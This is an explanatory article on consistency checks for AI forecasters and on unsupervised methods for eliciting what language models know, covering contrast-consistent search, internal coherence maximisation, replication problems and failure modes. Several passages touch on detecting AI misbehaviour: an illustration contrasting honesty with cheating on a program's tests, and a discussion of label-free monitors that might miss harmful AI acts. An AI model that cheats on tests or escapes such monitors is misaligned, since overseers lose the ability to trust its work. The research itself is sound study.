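For 0.6 and 0.5, the profit is about 0.01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for failing a check. The bettor secures it by moving the prices to about 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also off by 0.1, but the profit is nearly six times as large, because a change of 0.1 shifts the odds far more when a probability is close to 0 or 1.

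By this standard, o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, failed 58 per cent of the negation checks on questions from forecasting websites and 52 per cent of those on questions based on news articles.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A lower score is better. The table shows how strongly violations of some of the rules correlated with this score across forecasters. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

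| Rule | What the probabilities must satisfy | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not-A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a question get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
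| All ten rules | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional rule was the best guide to accuracy, perhaps because following it requires some understanding of how events affect one another. The negation rule was no guide to accuracy on the news questions. Only a few forecasters took part, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38, only slightly below the correlations for all ten rules.

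Making forecasts more consistent did not reliably make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini's probabilities with the ones a bettor exploiting the inconsistencies would have moved them to. The new forecasts broke the chosen consistency rules less often, but they did not reliably do better on other rules.

The example suggests why. If each forecast is scored by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, changing 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.45 is certain to improve the pair's combined score, but only by about 0.01. If the event happens, the total rises from −1.204 to −1.196. The correction removes the disagreement between the two forecasts but leaves any error they share. A forecaster who answers 50 per cent to everything already passes the negation and paraphrase checks, so no correction would change those answers.

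### Looking for truth inside a model

A language model may repeat a popular misconception even if its internal calculations contain the correct information. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes *contrast-consistent search*, a method meant to find that information without being told which answers are correct. The method gives the model each question twice, for example as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the activations, which are the numbers the network computes while processing each version, and removes the average difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No" endings.

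A *probe*, a simple formula, then turns each set of activations into a probability that the statement is true. Let *p*⁺ be the probability for the "Yes" version and *p*⁻ for the "No" version. The program adjusts the probe to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second part penalises indecision, since otherwise a probe could score zero by giving 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, while 1 and 0 give zero. Burns and colleagues reasoned that truth is consistent in this way and that few other features inside a language model are.

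Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can satisfy the formula perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" for every question with an even number of words, and the reverse for every other question. Both parts of the formula would then be zero.

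The formula allows every possible way of answering the questions. *N* questions give 2*N* statements and *N* constraints, each linking the two versions of one question, which leaves 2^*N* valid patterns. A wrong answer about cats conflicts only with its own negation, so the first premise of the checking argument fails. Reversing every answer also leaves the formula unchanged, so the researchers needed some known answers to learn which end of the probe's scale meant "true".

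The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that the program will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, several of them with a model called Chinchilla. In one, the probes were meant to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, but the researchers added "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. In another, each prompt reported that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion.

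The distraction was less obvious in a third experiment. In the examples at the start of each prompt, Alice correctly identified the topics of texts unless the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the probes then repeated her wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. The probes also made much the same predictions as a standard statistical method that ignores consistency, which suggests that the consistency rule contributed little.

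Rules that link different questions would exclude a random word such as "banana". Farquhar and colleagues doubt that such rules would single out truth, because information about what political groups, superstitious people or famous individuals believe is also useful to a model that predicts text from the internet. Each of those sets of beliefs might obey the same rules. The alternative-systems objection therefore applies here too, with the rival systems inside one model.

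*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) proposed a partial fix. The method sorts the activations into clusters and adjusts each cluster separately, which can remove a distracting feature that divides the data into groups. It does not guarantee that the most prominent remaining feature is truth.

### Labels that predict one another

*Internal coherence maximisation* does link different questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use it to label a set of claims as true or false without any human labels, then train the model on the result. They score a set of labels by

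α × [sum of ln P(each label | all the other labels)] − (number of contradictions),

where the language model supplies the probabilities and α sets how much they count. The first term resembles C. I. Lewis's definition of coherence. The second enforces simple rules, such as that two different answers to a sum can't both be right.

In one of their illustrations, the model has to label four claims:

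1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests.

The rules require exactly one of the first two claims to be true, and exactly one of the last two, which leaves 4 of the 16 possible patterns of true and false labels. Two of these favour honesty in one case and cheating in the other, so their labels predict one another badly. The other two favour either honesty in both cases or cheating in both. Both of these are consistent, and only what the model has already learned about the word "harmless" makes the pattern that favours honesty more probable.

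The program can't try every pattern of labels for thousands of claims, so it searches step by step. It starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label that the others make most likely, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, which helps it escape from a poor start.

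The table compares the accuracy of Llama 3 models given these labels with their accuracy given labels from people or an answer key.

| Task | With the method's own labels | With other labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) | 67.0% |
| Judging claims about common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) | 63.0% |
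| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person per example) | 53.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (answer key) | not reported |

People scored only about 60 per cent on the blog posts. Wen and colleagues also used the method to help train a chat assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Another Claude model did the scoring, so it may have shared some of the assistants' mistakes.

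The method failed on a task designed to defeat it. The researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and they did not tell the model. Its choices were no better than chance. The rule was coherent, but nothing the model had learned about good poems suggested it.

Labels can also be coherent without containing any information. When the researchers dropped the logical rules from the task of comparing replies, the search almost always gave every claim the same label, so the labels predicted one another very well.

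### Attempts to reproduce the results

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran the published program with the original settings and could not reproduce the results. On the task of comparing replies, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46 before the program had finished labelling 256 examples. On the blog posts, it reached about 65 per cent and fell back to 60. Someone with an answer key could stop the program when accuracy peaked, but the method is meant for tasks that have no answer key.

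They also found that a simpler method did nearly as well at comparing replies and marking maths. It had the model label each claim separately, removed the contradictions and trained the model on the result. A model shown one reply comparison with a *random* label came within a percentage point of a model shown correctly labelled examples. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from showing the model the form of the task.

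Coherence probably still helps. Wen and colleagues compared their labels with equally accurate labels whose mistakes were random, and their own gave much better results. The mistakes in a coherent set follow a pattern the model has already learned, so they may harm its performance less.

The result on common misconceptions has a different weakness. The data contain several answers to each question, and according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule used the answer key to determine which answers had to share a label. If four answers are all false and one is obviously so, the rule reveals that the other three are false too. That would be a real check against verified claims, but it would be accidental and wouldn't exist in a task without known answers.

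### Where the support comes from

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that the method works without anyone supplying correct labels because the model has already learned the information from an enormous amount of text. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability, which is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Internal coherence maximisation uses a close variant of this measure.

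They prove that, within a certain family of methods, preferring coherent answers gives the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy when the probabilities come from the closest available approximation to the process that produced the true answers. They argue that for language tasks, this approximation is a model trained on as much text as possible. The guarantee assumes that some correct labels are also available, and it is only as good as the approximation. The text people wrote takes the place of the verified claims in the checking argument, although nobody has verified most of it.

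Tests on opinions fit this account. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used the method to predict how people in different countries and political groups answer surveys. Across countries, accuracy was 71.7 per cent using examples labelled by the method and 71.2 per cent using examples with the real survey answers. Equally accurate but less coherent labels did about eight points worse. The method produced large gains for Turkey and Jordan, no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and a loss for Brazil. With one small model, it made results worse on three of four datasets.

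Errors that are common in the text, or more noticeable than the truth, are a greater danger. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods that use no correct labels, including contrast-consistent search and a substitute for internal coherence maximisation that needs less computation. When a prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen maths solution, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

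The methods were also about as confident in judging political ideals, which have no agreed answer, as in marking maths. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed. If someone used one of these methods to look for harmful acts by an AI system that no human would notice, they would have no correct answers to reveal that the method was following the wrong feature. The fifth premise is in doubt here, because the same model supplies the labels and judges how well they fit together.

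Adding a few verified claims can help, even if they concern a different subject. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on labelled comparisons of numbers, then used it to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. With the larger of two Llama models, the probe ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one 87 per cent of the time, but with the smaller model it did so only 67 per cent of the time. What a probe learns from easy claims therefore doesn't always carry over to hard ones. Combining such labels with consistency rules helped on some tests, but not reliably.

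Mahbub and colleagues instead asked for human answers to the survey questions that the other labels predicted least well. These answers improved the results more than the same number of answers to arbitrary questions did. The method is a sensible way to find gaps in a pattern, but it would seldom lead anyone to check a mistake that all the other labels strongly support.
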